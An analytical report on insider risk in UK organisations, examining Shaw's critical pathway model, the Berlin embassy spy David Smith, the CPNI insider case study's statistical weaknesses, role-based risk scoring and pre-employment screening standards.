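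Shaw has revised the model since 2015. In *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security*, he adds organisational stressors, such as mergers and redundancies, and community stressors, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which make the model less dependent on individual misfortune. He also adds social identity stress, which arises when an employee's values conflict with the employer's, for example over public health rules at work. Shaw has also added immaturity to the predispositions and extended the end of the pathway to include "crime scripts", the steps people take to carry out the act. He describes his recent additions as useful hypotheses and asks practitioners to report what they have observed.

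### David Smith at the Berlin embassy

David Smith worked as a security guard at the British Embassy in Berlin from 2016 until his arrest in 2021. In February 2023 a judge sentenced him to 13 years and 2 months in prison for eight offences under the Official Secrets Act 1911. *R -v- David Smith (T20220290) Sentencing Remarks* (Wall, 2023) sets out the facts the judge found after hearing Smith's evidence and rejecting his account.

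Smith began collecting documents in 2018. He went into offices at night, after staff had left, and photographed papers from desks and drawers. Some were marked secret, including a report from cabinet members to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. He stored photographs of staff details in a computer folder whose name suggested holiday pictures. In 2020 he also filmed the offices methodically, often including the view from the window so that a viewer could work out where each room was.

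In May 2020 Smith wrote anonymously to a military attaché at the Russian embassy, enclosed a booklet of British staff and promised more. That November he sent another attaché photographs of colleagues, annotated with their personal details. The Russians paid him enough to live on without his usual bank withdrawals. In August 2021 the British authorities, who by then suspected him, staged a visit by a man posing as a Russian defector called "Dmitry". Smith kept an extra copy of Dmitry's document and filmed Dmitry's face from the embassy's security footage. By the time Smith was sentenced, the case had cost taxpayers £820,000.

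Smith's case was a disclosure of information in the five-category scheme. On the spectrum of intent, he was self-initiated, because he joined as an ordinary employee and approached the Russians himself. NPSA's case study of Smith, *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk*, treats the money as a secondary motive that may have made it harder for him to stop. Smith had only low-level clearance, and NPSA sensibly concludes that people with little formal access can still interest a hostile state.

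Some stages of the critical pathway fit Smith's case well. The stressors in NPSA's account include his wife's return to Ukraine, his self-reported depression and, later, living alone during the pandemic. NPSA also mentions heavy drinking. His concerning behaviours were evident to colleagues, who, according to Wall, heard him criticise Britain and Germany and got the impression that he sympathised with Russia and President Putin.

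The other stages fit less well. The only hint of a predisposition in NPSA's account is that financial difficulties reportedly prompted Smith's move to Germany in about 2002, and Wall gave him some credit for previous good character. On the organisational response, neither Wall nor NPSA says whether anyone reported Smith's remarks or whether a manager acted on them. Smith was under suspicion from late 2020 or early 2021 but stayed in his job and kept offending. He may have been left there deliberately to gather evidence, but Wall did not know how the authorities had run the investigation.

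Wall and NPSA also disagree about the cause. Wall held that Smith's anti-British and anti-western feelings were the "direct cause" of his offending, and saw no logical causal link between depression and a decision to betray one's country. NPSA describes a "perfect storm" of depression, drink, isolation and hostility, and says the judge thought these factors together influenced Smith's decision, which misreads the sentencing remarks. But Wall had no medical evidence and was deciding how much blame Smith deserved, so his conclusion does not prove that loneliness and drinking played no part. The disagreement matters for prevention because an offer of counselling might have helped if Smith acted out of loneliness, but would probably have done little if he was a convinced supporter of Russia.

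NPSA also notes that the pandemic made sensitive material easier to reach because fewer staff were in the building. This may help explain why Smith could film the offices so thoroughly in 2020, but it cannot explain why he started, since he had already been photographing documents at night for about two years.

### How strong is the evidence for the pathway?

Smith's case shows how easy it is to fill in the stages of the pathway once the outcome is known. Most people's lives contain a separation, a money problem or a quarrel at work, and an investigator who knows that someone became a spy will find one and treat it as significant. Shaw and Sellers caution that hindsight makes it seem as if there were obvious warnings, and admit that the ability to predict who will commit a harmful act is "not well established".

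The people in the sample were also unusual in having been caught. In CREST's digest, Martin argues that the number of known cases in an organisation measures its ability to detect them, and that the most capable insiders stay hidden for years. If careful insiders drink, argue and complain less than careless ones, a model based on known cases will exaggerate how visible the signs are. The same problem affects NPSA's fourth principle, which relies on reviews of known cases to show that organisations can see the signs.

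Kennedy adds that Shaw built the pathway from a very mixed group of intentional insiders and did not distinguish between types of event, limitations he says Shaw has acknowledged. Someone who shoots colleagues and someone who sells a customer list may both have been under stress, but the important warning signs probably differ, so a pathway general enough to fit both gives managers little guidance about either.

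The pathway also leaves out accidents, as Kennedy points out. A busy employee with no grievance, personality problem or hostile plan can send a file to the wrong person because the email program filled in the address automatically. NPSA covers accidents under its third principle, so an employer that built its whole programme around the pathway would be ignoring much of NPSA's advice.

Shaw and Sellers suggested giving people points for each risk factor and comparing the totals with known cases. Shaw describes two tools that do this, one taking about two hours per case and the other 20 minutes, and reports that their scores correlate closely. This shows that the quick tool is a fair substitute for the slow one, but not that either can identify future offenders, because both rest on the same model. To test whether they can, researchers would have to score employees in advance, including many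 who never do anything wrong, and then see who offends. Shaw calls the pathway a useful heuristic and says he never conceived of it as the definitive method.

The pathway seems best suited to managers who are already worried about someone. They can use it to ask what has changed in the person's life, who else has noticed and whether the employer has made things worse. Using it to score a whole workforce would mostly produce false alarms.

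### Bad people or bad circumstances?

Shaw and Sellers write, "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." This claim is difficult to test because, if a seemingly well-adjusted employee sells secrets, a defender of the claim can always reply that the crime proves the person was not well adjusted.

The MAP-IT framework (Multiple Approach Pathways to Insider Threat) is based on the idea that ordinary psychology can produce insider events, and it has three pathways. People on the unintentional pathway are broadly loyal but take shortcuts. People on the intentional pathway set out to help themselves, harm the organisation or serve an outside cause. The ambivalent pathway lies between these two and covers people whose loyalties conflict. They may like their colleagues and need the salary but think the employer has betrayed its values, and they look for a way to keep seeing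 themselves as decent.

Reality Winner, the American intelligence contractor who leaked a secret report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, is one of the framework's examples of ambivalence. She was unhappy at work and angry about politics, but calling her a malicious traitor would miss what an employer might have done about her discontent. MAP-IT also covers accidents and a bad working atmosphere, which a search for troubled individuals can overlook. Its weakness is that, like the critical pathway, it explains known cases after the event, and its lists of risk factors are still hypotheses. *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* (2021) lends some support to the general idea, since it too found several routes to an insider act and types of insider other than the disgruntled employee.

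In CREST's digest, Martin criticises the popular picture of insiders as a few "rotten apples". He objects that it treats risk as a fixed property of a person and ignores the influence of work and home. It also divides staff into the trusted and the rotten, when risk varies by degrees, and helps vendors sell software that supposedly finds the bad ones. His criticism applies to the claim about well-adjusted people, but not to the whole critical pathway, which includes stress and the employer's own mistakes. Shaw's work has also led to software that searches employees' communications for unusual levels of anger, blame and victimisation, which is at least close to what Martin distrusts. The metaphor does fit seeded insiders, who are hostile before they join.

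Situational crime prevention, an approach from criminology, avoids much of this argument because it concentrates on the setting of a crime rather than the character of the criminal. It aims to make an offence harder, riskier, less rewarding, less provoked and less easy to excuse. In Smith's case, locked cabinets and clear desks would have made the photography harder. Night patrols in pairs would have made it riskier, as would security cameras if someone other than the guard reviewed the footage. A staff booklet with fewer personal details would have been worth less to the Russians. None of these measures depends on knowing whether Smith was depressed, greedy or devoted to Putin, and locked cabinets also protect against a cleaner throwing away the wrong papers.

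Kennedy criticises the critical pathway for leaving out situational prevention and for not using a standard behavioural science model that explains action by capability, opportunity and motivation. The criticism of the pathway is fair, but it only partly applies to the UK guidance, because NPSA teaches those three conditions alongside the pathway and advises employers to address each of them. NPSA also warns that the conditions interact, because a person with a strong enough motive may acquire new skills or create an opportunity. This limits what situational measures can prevent, as do opportunities that come with the job. Smith had his because an embassy needs someone in the building at night.

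So employers still have to pay attention to people, and how they respond to a worrying sign matters. Martin recommends a welfare approach, in which the organisation tries to help with whatever is troubling the person before it considers punishment. If the concern turns out to be groundless, a supportive conversation will have done little harm, whereas an accusation may create the resentment the employer feared. But Shaw knows of many cases in which therapy failed to prevent an insider act, and urges security managers not to assume that an employee in therapy no longer poses a risk.

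## What did the UK's study of insider cases find?

NPSA relies heavily on one source, the Insider Data Collection Study, for evidence on how real insiders have behaved. CPNI carried out the study in two rounds, in 2009 and 2013, and published the main findings in April 2013. The second round covered about 120 cases of people who deliberately misused their access. The study's best-known result is that few of them had joined intending to do harm. Most employers see only a handful of cases themselves, so a collection of 120 is useful, but they cannot use it to work out how likely their own staff are to offend.

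### Where the cases came from

CPNI studied insider cases from the UK and overseas, looking at how and why each act occurred and what could have prevented it. Some of the insiders worked under employment laws and screening rules different from the UK's, so the study's percentages may not reflect British workplaces.

NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security*, which summarises the main results for managers, does not explain how CPNI found the cases, which industries they came from or how researchers classified them. How the cases were found matters because every method of collecting them favours some kinds of insider. Court records contain crimes that prosecutors could prove, employers who volunteer cases to a security authority probably take security more seriously than most, and newspapers report on spies more than on payroll clerks. *Ongoing Personnel Security* also presents the two rounds as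 a single study, so readers cannot tell whether anything changed between 2009 and 2013.

The study still shapes advice. NPSA used it, along with other research, to choose the seven elements of its maturity model, a scale organisations use to rate their own personnel security. Pre-employment screening and insider risk assessment are two of the seven.

### How the insiders began

According to NPSA, employees who had no malicious intent when they joined carried out three-quarters of the acts in the study. Many had worked for their organisation for some years before they took an opportunity to exploit their access. Deliberate infiltration accounted for 6% of cases. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, a police science magazine article about Paul Martin's work, takes that figure from CPNI's April 2013 report.

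In 120 cases, these percentages represent about 90 people who turned after joining and about 7 infiltrators, leaving about 23 who fit neither description. CPNI may have been unable to establish what those 23 intended when they were hired. Recruitment by an outsider doesn't explain the gap alone, because an employee recruited by a criminal gang in their third year also joined without malicious intent.

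Only seven of the 120 cases involved infiltrators, which is a small number to base a policy on. Even if the cases had been a random sample of all insider cases, the true share of infiltrators could easily have been anywhere from 3% to 12%. The sample was not random, and infiltrators are probably harder to catch than other insiders, since a foreign intelligence service may have trained them to avoid attention.

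It is also difficult to establish years later whether an insider intended harm when they joined. The main witness is the offender, who has a good reason to deny having planned the crime, and the employer may prefer to believe that its recruitment was sound. NPSA adds that the employees' "loyalties changed after recruitment", which is a stronger claim than that they had no plan when they joined. A clerk who takes a bribe in their fifth year may be no less loyal than in their first, and may not have had the chance before.

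The 6% figure concerns when the intention arose, not how fast, so it doesn't support the inference in *An outsider's perspective on insider risk* that insider intentions typically develop gradually. A person can join in good faith, work contentedly for six years and then decide to steal a database on the day of their redundancy meeting.

The article also argues that pre-employment screening has limited value because most incidents happen after hiring. This argument has some merit, but the 6% counts only infiltrators who got past whatever checks they faced. If screening had turned away nine infiltrators for every one who got in, the seven in the study would be all that remained of seventy who tried. Had all seventy got in, acted and been caught, infiltrators would have made up 70 of 183 cases, or 38%. The nine-to-one ratio is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but the example shows that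 a low share of infiltrators could mean either that infiltration is rare or that screening works.

Screening helps defend against infiltrators, and it can also pick up a history of fraud in an applicant who has no plans to commit any more. The NPSA guide that reports the three-quarters figure lists inadequate pre-employment screening among the things that make an organisation vulnerable.

### What they did, and why

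NPSA's guide lists unauthorised disclosure of information, process corruption, corporate espionage and theft among the more common acts. Motives vary and are often mixed. The guide lists money, revenge, notoriety, political or religious ideology, and fear or coercion, but not how common each was, so an employer cannot use it to decide, for example, whether to spend more on debt counselling or on handling grievances. Its summary of the study also gives no breakdown by sex, age or type of contract.

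CPNI's *Insider misuse of IT systems* (2013), a short paper published the month after the main findings, sorts most such misuse into five groups: helping an outsider to break into a network, removing sensitive information, looking up records illegally or corrupting a process, sabotaging systems, and fraud. It draws on CPNI's case collection and other sources, such as a survey of security breaches.

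Cases in the first group came from several infrastructure sectors. Employees plugged in USB sticks carrying malicious software, which then connected to an attacker over the internet and received instructions. In most of these cases, the attackers either found it too difficult to get in by spear-phishing (phishing aimed at a particular target) or were able to cultivate an employee. This gives some support to CPNI's argument that stronger technical defences make insiders more attractive to outsiders. The cases show that attackers sometimes turn to insiders for this reason, but not how often.

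Employees about to join a rival committed many of the thefts of intellectual property. They copied files to portable devices or emailed them to private accounts, either to pass the work off as their own or to make the next job easier. CPNI contrasts them with state spies, who use similar methods but are not usually about to leave. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, spent years copying documents from secure databases onto portable media and uploading them at home for his Russian handlers. Daniel Houghton, who worked for the British intelligence service MI6 from 2007 to 2009, downloaded more than 7,000 secret files and tried to sell them to the Dutch security services, who tipped off MI6.

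Delisle and Houghton both had privileges that let them extract files from databases closed to most staff. An employer that watches only for people exceeding their permissions would have missed them both.

Jessica Harper worked in the fraud department of Lloyds Bank and stole £2.4 million by submitting false invoices over five years. She felt she deserved the money for working such long hours. Her case would fit two of CPNI's groups, process corruption and fraud, so percentages based on these groups would depend on which one the researcher chose. Her motive is just as hard to classify, because she wanted money but a researcher could reasonably have coded her sense of entitlement as a grievance.

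CPNI's main example of sabotage is Vitek Boden, who had worked for the company that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for Maroochy Shire Council in Queensland, Australia. After he resigned and the council refused him a job, he took revenge by interfering with the controls, releasing 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers. Because he had already left the company, he did not strictly fit CPNI's definition of an insider, which required legitimate access. CPNI evidently applied the definition loosely, at least in its examples.

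In CPNI's experience, monitoring systems could often identify the culprit after a computer crime but could not detect earlier activity that might have raised suspicion.

### Failings in the workplace

Poor security habits were often present where the insiders acted. NPSA's guide reports that staff ignored the rules, while managers either did not know or did not deal with it effectively. The most common lapses were:

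- staff leaving security containers open or unlocked;
- colleagues sharing passwords;
- staff leaving computers unlocked and letting others use them while logged on;
- sensitive information lying unsupervised on desks;
- employers failing to enforce pass access to restricted areas.

These lapses could contribute to an insider act in two ways. They make the act easier, since a shared password gives the thief both access and someone else to blame. Staff may also conclude from them that nobody checks. If the first effect is stronger, better locks and separate logins would help even in an office with a bad atmosphere, but if the second is stronger, they would achieve much less without better supervision.

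Management was the other recurring weakness. A lack of supervision and unresolved problems at work often prevented early discovery of the insider's activity. Meanwhile, the employee grew more disaffected, and behaviour such as absenteeism, anti-social conduct and quarrels with colleagues became more frequent or extreme. NPSA's research also found that uncertainty and anxiety among staff were behind some insider acts, so NPSA wants managers to deliver difficult news promptly.

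NPSA's guide also contains longer lists of factors that it doesn't explicitly credit to the study. Organisational factors include weak grievance procedures and management that erodes loyalty. Individual factors include debt, addiction, bereavement, psychological problems, criminal proceedings, conflicts of interest and approaches from journalists. *Insider threat* (2017), by the British security company NCC Group, cites a CPNI report that grouped warning signs into personality traits, lifestyle issues and workplace behaviours, and treated them as relevant only if they were frequent or severe.

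NPSA's poster-style summary, *Personnel Security* (2015), reduces the factors to four on the employee's side and four on the company's. The employee's are personal problems, physical or psychological problems, a decline in work performance and uncertain employment conditions. But uncertain employment is largely the employer's doing, and a decline in performance might be a symptom of trouble, or even a result of the insider act, rather than a cause. NPSA calls all eight "factors that increase the risk of an insider act", but the study cannot establish that because it covered only insider acts.

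### The missing comparison group

NPSA's accounts of the study give no figures for people who did not offend. Shaw and Sellers's figures on stressful events have the same weakness.

Take employment status, with invented figures. Suppose that permanent staff committed 80% of the acts in a collection of cases. This sounds like a reason to worry about permanent staff, but if they make up 90% of the workforce, they offend less than their numbers would suggest. In a workforce of 100,000 with 100 known cases, 80 cases among 90,000 permanent staff is 0.89 per thousand, while 20 cases among 10,000 others is 2 per thousand. Permanent staff therefore offend at under half the rate of everyone else. The same 80% leads to the opposite conclusion if the workforce is different:

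| Permanent share of the workforce | Cases per 1,000 permanent staff | Cases per 1,000 others | Permanent rate compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.89 | 2.00 | Less than half |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | The same |
| 70% | 1.14 | 0.67 | About 1.7 times as high |

If a group accounts for a share *c* of the cases and a share *w* of the workforce, its rate of cases relative to everyone else's is *c*/(1 − *c*) divided by *w*/(1 − *w*). A case collection provides only *c*. If *c* is 80% and *w* is 90%, the relative rate is 4 divided by 9, or about 0.44.

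The same problem affects the findings on sex, age and length of service. If most known insiders in an industry were men in their thirties and forties, it might be because men of that age did most of the work there. The finding that many insiders had been in post for some years is also less informative than it looks, because most staff at many employers have been in post that long.

The same problem affects the findings on workplace failings. If colleagues shared passwords in 70% of the offices where insiders acted, and also in 70% of all other offices, password-sharing would not help an employer predict where the next case would occur. NPSA's own guide quotes a survey from autumn 2012 that gives an idea of how common poor management is. Only 55% of employees felt fully or well informed about what was happening in their organisation, and very few of the other 45% can have committed insider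 acts.

None of this makes the advice wrong. Sharing passwords is a bad idea whatever the study found, because it destroys the record of who did what. The comparison matters most when an employer wants to single people out, for example by watching contractors more closely than permanent staff. In *Personnel Security Risk Assessment* (2013), published two months after the main findings, CPNI declined to indicate which group of employees might pose the greatest threat. It left each organisation to judge that from its knowledge of its own business.

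A better study would use the same 120 cases but compare each insider with several colleagues who had similar jobs and access and had done nothing wrong, as far as anyone knew. Researchers would look up the same facts about everyone. If 40% of the insiders had serious debts and only 10% of their colleagues did, debt would be worth a manager's attention. Medical researchers use this method, called a case-control study, for rare diseases. It is harder to use for insiders because an employer would have to open the files of innocent people. Those files also usually contain less information, because investigators look into a spy's bank account and marriage but not those of colleagues.

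### Cases that nobody counted

CPNI could study only insiders who had been caught. This affects the results most when detection rates differ between groups. In the invented workforce above, with 90% of staff permanent, suppose that employers catch half of the permanent staff who offend but only a quarter of the others, perhaps because managers supervise contractors less. The 80 known cases among permanent staff would then represent 160 real ones, and the 20 among the others would represent 80. The permanent staff would have offended at 1.8 per thousand and the others at 8 per thousand, so the ratio between the two rates would be twice the ratio calculated from known cases.

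A collection of cases made at a particular date also misses long-running acts that are still going on, which makes insider activity look shorter than it is. Harper's fraud ran for five years and Delisle's spying also lasted for years, so anyone collecting cases in the middle of either would have left it out. Petty cases are probably scarce as well, since few employers would tell a national security authority about a clerk who looked up a neighbour's address.

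CPNI's old definition also excluded accidents from both rounds of the study. Its 2013 risk assessment method excluded accidental damage too, though CPNI noted that measures against insiders might also protect against other threats. If an employer has 50 insider events in a year under the 2023 definition and 45 are mistakes, the three-quarters figure does not apply to those 45.

The old definition could also leave out cases like one from January 2013, which NPSA uses to illustrate manipulation. A manager who had been made redundant by a communications company told former colleagues that he was back as a contractor and waiting for his new pass and laptop. He tried to get into the building, and persuaded one employee to help him into the computer systems. Neither of them clearly counted as an insider at the time, but both would now.

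The material has also aged. The thieves in CPNI's paper on computer misuse relied on USB sticks, portable hard drives and private webmail. A thief today might use a cloud storage account or paste documents into an AI chatbot. The study's findings about human factors, such as grievances that managers ignored, have probably dated less.

### What newer UK figures add

NPSA does not appear to have published a successor to the study. Its insider risk page, as archived in April 2026, listed leadership guidance, a cost-estimation tool and crisis simulations under recent developments, but no new collection of cases. When NPSA changed its definitions in 2023, it cited "extensive and ongoing research" but gave no figures, so it may hold later data that it has not published.

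Commercial surveys fill some of the gap, though not very well. *Insider risk* (2026), from the UK practice of the accountancy firm PwC, reports that 33% of the organisations surveyed had experienced an insider-related incident in the previous 12 months. PwC questioned senior leaders in risk, legal, finance and technology between December 2025 and February 2026, in industries including financial services, retail, sport and leisure.

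PwC does not state how many people answered. But the results of its single-answer questions are all multiples of one fifteenth, rounded to the nearest percent, such as 7%, 13%, 20% and 27%. This strongly suggests that there were about 15 respondents and that "33%" means five organisations. With a random sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 58%. The uncertainty here is greater because the survey covered only one firm's clients.

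PwC recorded a further 13%, or about two respondents, as "Unsure / Would prefer not to say". It takes this as a sign that many organisations lack a consistent way to identify and classify incidents, but the two executives may equally have been unwilling to discuss an embarrassing case with their consultants. PwC's better argument is that organisations tend to classify incidents by outcome, as a fraud or a cyber attack, and so overlook the employee involved. Only 40% of its respondents had fully reassessed insider risk in the previous year.

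CPNI's paper on computer misuse quotes the 2013 information security breaches survey, which had several hundred responses. Among organisations with more than 250 staff, 84% had experienced an insider-related security breach, and 31% had experienced misuse of confidential information. Only 6% of respondents reported sabotage of systems or data, the one category that CPNI treated as purely malicious. The 84% is not comparable with PwC's 33% because the two surveys counted different things, so the lower figure does not show that insider incidents had become rarer.

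Estimates of how much harm is deliberate vary just as widely. Staff deliberately caused 10% of companies' most serious breaches in the 2013 survey, and CPNI thought that some of those cases were not malicious. NCC Group, on the other hand, cites IBM research in which people with legitimate access were behind up to 60% of attacks on businesses, three-quarters of them with malicious intent. Together those figures imply that malicious insiders carry out as many as 45% of attacks. One survey counted each company's worst breach and the other counted attacks, which may explain part of the difference. (IBM's three-quarters also has nothing to do with CPNI's, which concerns people who had *no* malicious intent when they joined.)

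In a British survey by Cifas, a fraud prevention organisation, 18% of workers admitted to having sold company login details for money, Hale reports in *'These findings aren’t isolated incidents'*. If this were accurate for all workers, a company of 200 people would have 36 sellers on average. That is very hard to reconcile with the official view that malicious insider activity is relatively rare, even allowing for undetected cases. Hale also describes the same result as workers selling "company information", which is a broader act, so the wording of the survey question matters. The figure is a reason to ask staff about the subject in confidence, but a poor basis for estimating how many of them are criminals.

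The police instead screened their whole workforce. After a serving officer, Wayne Couzens, murdered Sarah Everard, UK policing checked more than 307,000 personnel, an exercise that *An outsider's perspective on insider risk* dates to January 2024. Because the check covered everyone, not only known offenders, forces could calculate rates of detected misconduct for officers and civilian staff, or for new recruits and veterans. It would still find only misconduct that had left some trace, and Martin cautions that screening alone cannot solve the problem.

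## How does an employer decide which roles are risky and whom to hire?

Employers cannot use the 2013 study to identify which of their staff are likely to offend, but they can work out how much damage someone could do in each job. NPSA advises employers to assess this before they recruit, and to check applicants more closely for riskier jobs.

### Starting with the job

NPSA's *Role Based Security Risk Assessment* (2020) sets out six steps. The employer identifies its critical assets, identifies the threat, assesses how likely the threat is, assesses the impact, reviews its existing measures and proposes new ones where necessary. NPSA's *Illustrative Role-based Risk Assessment case study in a Small Medium Enterprise* applies the method to an invented manufacturer with about 500 staff.

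The manufacturer's security manager asks colleagues from across the business to go through an ordinary working day and name everything they use. The manager enters the answers in an asset register, noting what each asset does, who owns it and whether the business could carry on without it. Some critical assets would be easy to overlook. For example, only one engineer understands the ageing production line, and nobody has tested the main server's backup. NPSA advises showing the register only to people who need it, which makes sense because it would also help a saboteur.

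The threats depend on the company's circumstances. Its products are unlikely to interest terrorists, but competitors poach its sales staff, overseas firms want its manufacturing process and recent redundancies have caused resentment. The company describes each threat as a specific event, such as an employee sending research data to a competitor. In its 2013 guide, CPNI asked for this level of detail because selling a file to a rival may differ in likelihood and impact from passing it to terrorists.

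NPSA's 2023 guidance lists five types of event as prompts, which differ slightly from the five categories in its online modules. The 2023 list splits sabotage into physical and electronic, and leaves out violence. An employer that worked only from this list could miss violence, which the manufacturer's assessment includes but rates as unlikely.

The employer next works out who could carry out each event. CPNI grouped people by their access, which often cuts across job titles, and considered how often they had it and how well the surroundings protected the asset. It told assessors to ignore motive at this stage, because if they assumed that low-paid staff steal or that contractors leak, they would not look properly at everyone else with the same access. In one of CPNI's examples, an insider switches off a fire alarm and burns down the server room. The assessors list the security manager, four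 team leaders, eight server engineers and four fire wardens, then realise that nobody in the meeting knows what access the fire wardens have.

### A payroll clerk and a system administrator

The employer scores each event from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. CPNI divided likelihood into three factors:

- Intent is how determined the insider is to carry out the act.
- Capability is whether the insider has the skills, knowledge and resources to succeed.
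- Opportunity is the insider's access, combined with the weakness of the surroundings.

Assessors chose one score from 1 to 5 for all three factors together, and CPNI gave no rule for combining them. This is a weakness because someone with a strong motive and the right skills but no access is very unlikely to succeed, yet an assessor who mentally averages the three factors will choose a score near the middle.

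The table compares two jobs at NPSA's manufacturer. The scores and priorities are NPSA's, and 1 is the highest priority. The measures in the last row are illustrative.

| | Payroll clerk | System administrator |
|---|---|---|
| What the access allows | Inventing an employee and collecting the wages | Sending research data to a competitor |
| Likelihood | 1 | 3 |
| Impact | 2 | 4 |
| Priority | 4 | 1 |
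| Measure that fits | Keep the rule that a senior colleague approves each new record | Send a log of the administrator's activity to someone else, and require a second person's approval for bulk copying |

The clerk would need an accomplice to approve the false record, and in a small office colleagues would probably notice a made-up name. The administrator faces neither obstacle. NPSA lists IT support among the roles that could carry out all five of the unauthorised disclosures it considers, including disclosure of the customer database and staff records. A simple way to identify risky jobs is to count how many of the risky events each role could carry out.

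The clerk also poses a risk, because human resources staff could sell colleagues' personal details. NPSA scores this risk as 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact. These staff can open only parts of the database and would need specialist skills to extract the rest, although they could print what they see.

NPSA's scoring is less role-based than its name implies. The score of 3 for leaking research data covers both the research team and IT support, but it is based on competitors trying to hire the researchers, which has little bearing on the risk from an IT contractor. An employer that wants to compare jobs should score the same event separately for each job.

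In the last two steps, CPNI listed the existing measures for each group, asked whether they were adequate, and gave each improvement an owner and a completion date. Measures did not have to concern people, since a security door may be the best way to reduce an insider risk. At the invented manufacturer, better auditing of the databases would help against both deliberate theft and misdirected emails.

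A low score is not a reason to remove a control, because the score may depend on that control. The false employee scores 1 partly because a senior colleague has to approve the record. If the company dropped that rule, the score would be too low. NPSA recommends reviewing the register at least once a year, and sooner after a major incident.

### How much the numbers can bear

The scores are ordinal, so they rank risks without measuring the distance between them. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Many organisations still multiply likelihood by impact and rank the results. CPNI defined risk as the product of the two but did not multiply the scores, because a rare but severe risk could get the same result as a common but minor one. It plotted each risk on a five-by-five grid instead, and NPSA does the same.

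Likelihood and impact scores can't always show which of two risks is worse, because the answer depends on the probabilities and losses behind the scores. The sale of the manufacturer's customer database to a British competitor scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and the sale of staff details scores 2 and 4, so both products are 8. If, to use invented values, a likelihood of 4 means a 20% chance each year and a 2 means 2%, and an impact of 2 means £20,000 and a 4 means £1 million, the expected annual loss is £4,000 for the customer database and £20,000 for the staff details. If an impact of 4 means only £100,000, the expected loss from the staff details falls to £2,000, and the customer database becomes the worse risk.

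The grid avoids multiplying likelihood by impact, but someone still has to decide where one priority ends and the next begins. CPNI called its approach impact-driven, and NPSA wants risks with a very high impact among the top priorities. Yet NPSA's example ranks damage to a robotic arm, with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of only 1, above the sale of staff details. A company may reasonably deal with frequent problems first, but it should do so deliberately.

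CPNI also suggested averaging the participants' scores to keep the meeting moving. If two people choose 1 and two choose 5, the average is 3, which none of them chose, and the group loses the chance to find out why they disagree. Unlike CPNI, ProtectUK, a police advice service, rates impact in up to seven areas and keeps the highest rating, so that several trivial effects don't dilute one very serious effect.

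Comparing departments is harder still. NPSA suggests that large organisations repeat the exercise in each department, but CPNI told assessors to give the most likely threat on their list a 5 and the least likely a 1. A threat scored 5 in the canteen may therefore be less likely than one scored 2 in the finance department, and head office cannot combine the results unless all the departments agree what each number means.

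The written reasons beside each score are more useful than the score, because a colleague can dispute them. For example, NPSA gives a likelihood score of 1 to the risk that an employee lets in an outsider who damages the production line, because other staff would see the intruder during working hours. But it also says that staff do not challenge strangers and are used to visitors wandering around, which makes the 1 doubtful.

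### Checking the applicant

A role assessment helps the employer decide how thoroughly to screen each applicant. According to NPSA's *Employment Screening* (2025), screening should deter people who want to harm the organisation from applying, detect those who apply anyway and deny them the job. Screening applies to contractors and temporary staff as well as employees, and to people who move between roles.

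NPSA's detailed handbook, *Employment Screening* (2023), puts the identity check first. NHS Employers, which publishes hiring standards for the health service, explains that every other check is invalid if the employer cannot prove who the applicant is.

An employer can check an applicant's identity by examining documents or searching databases. The employer can compare a passport photograph with the applicant's face, but only an expert will spot a good forgery. A database search looks for traces of the person's life, such as electoral registration and credit records, though young people and recent arrivals often have thin records for innocent reasons. A long and varied history is hard to fake, but it proves only that the identity exists, not that it belongs to the applicant. NPSA therefore tells employers to question applicants about what the search found. It also recommends using both document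 checks and database searches for at least some posts.

The right-to-work check establishes whether the applicant may legally take the job. It reveals nothing about honesty, unless the documents are false.

The employer checks an applicant's employment history by confirming dates, posts, duties, salary, reasons for leaving and any gaps. NPSA advises covering at least three years and, ideally, two separate employers. References seldom reveal misconduct, because many employers fear legal action and confirm only the dates and job title. The new employer should also check that the referee's company exists, and should not rely on a telephone number the applicant supplied.

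Employers need to check qualifications with the university or professional body, because a certificate may come from a "degree mill", a business that sells bogus degrees. Some degree mills also claim approval from bogus accreditation agencies. NPSA sees no reason to skip this check for an engineer or accountant who qualified 20 years ago.

For most jobs, an employer may ask only about unspent convictions, those whose legal rehabilitation period has not ended. A basic criminal record check covers these. A standard check adds spent convictions, and an enhanced check may also include information from local police. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) carries out the checks in England and Wales. In July, a basic check took 0.7 days on average, a standard check 1.1 and an enhanced check 13.1, according to DBS's *Police Performance Information* (2026). A conviction need not rule the applicant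 out, and NPSA asks employers to consider how relevant the conviction is to the post, how old it is and whether it forms part of a pattern.

NPSA reserves financial checks mainly for sensitive posts and jobs that involve handling money. Interpreting the results takes judgement, because an applicant with large debts may be making a serious effort to repay them. An employer that decides in advance what would count against an applicant is less likely to treat two similar people differently.

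An applicant's time abroad is harder to check because British criminal record services cannot access foreign records, and other countries keep different records and delete them after different periods. If the checks are impossible, NPSA allows the employer either to reject the applicant, without treating the missing checks as evidence of dishonesty, or to hire them with restrictions that reflect the remaining doubt.

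Interviews give applicants a chance to explain gaps and contradictions. Employers may also search for applicants online when a role justifies it, but they can easily mistake someone with the same name for the applicant, and NPSA warns against basing a decision on the search results alone.

### The two main standards

The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) applies to civil servants, the armed forces and government contractors. UK Government (2024) sets out its four checks: identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. They take place after the applicant accepts a provisional offer, and normally the employer makes a formal offer only if the applicant passes. A supplier can carry out the checks itself. People who pass can have access to information classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest of the government's three levels, and exceptionally to SECRET material under supervision,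 but BPSS is not a security clearance.

Private employers and screening companies widely use British Standard BS 7858 when screening for jobs in which the safety or security of people, property or data matters. NSI (2019), a certification body for the security industry, explained that top management remains responsible for the screening even if it delegates it, and that screeners must be honest too.

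| Check | NPSA minimum level | NPSA medium level | NPSA high level | BPSS | BS 7858:2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with address |
| Criminal record | Applicant's own declaration | Basic check | Basic check | Unspent convictions | Yes |
| Employment history | No | Reference from latest employer | Also dates, posts and reasons for leaving | At least three years | At least three years |
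| Longest gap without evidence | Not set | Not set | Not set | Under six months | 31 days |
| Finances | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

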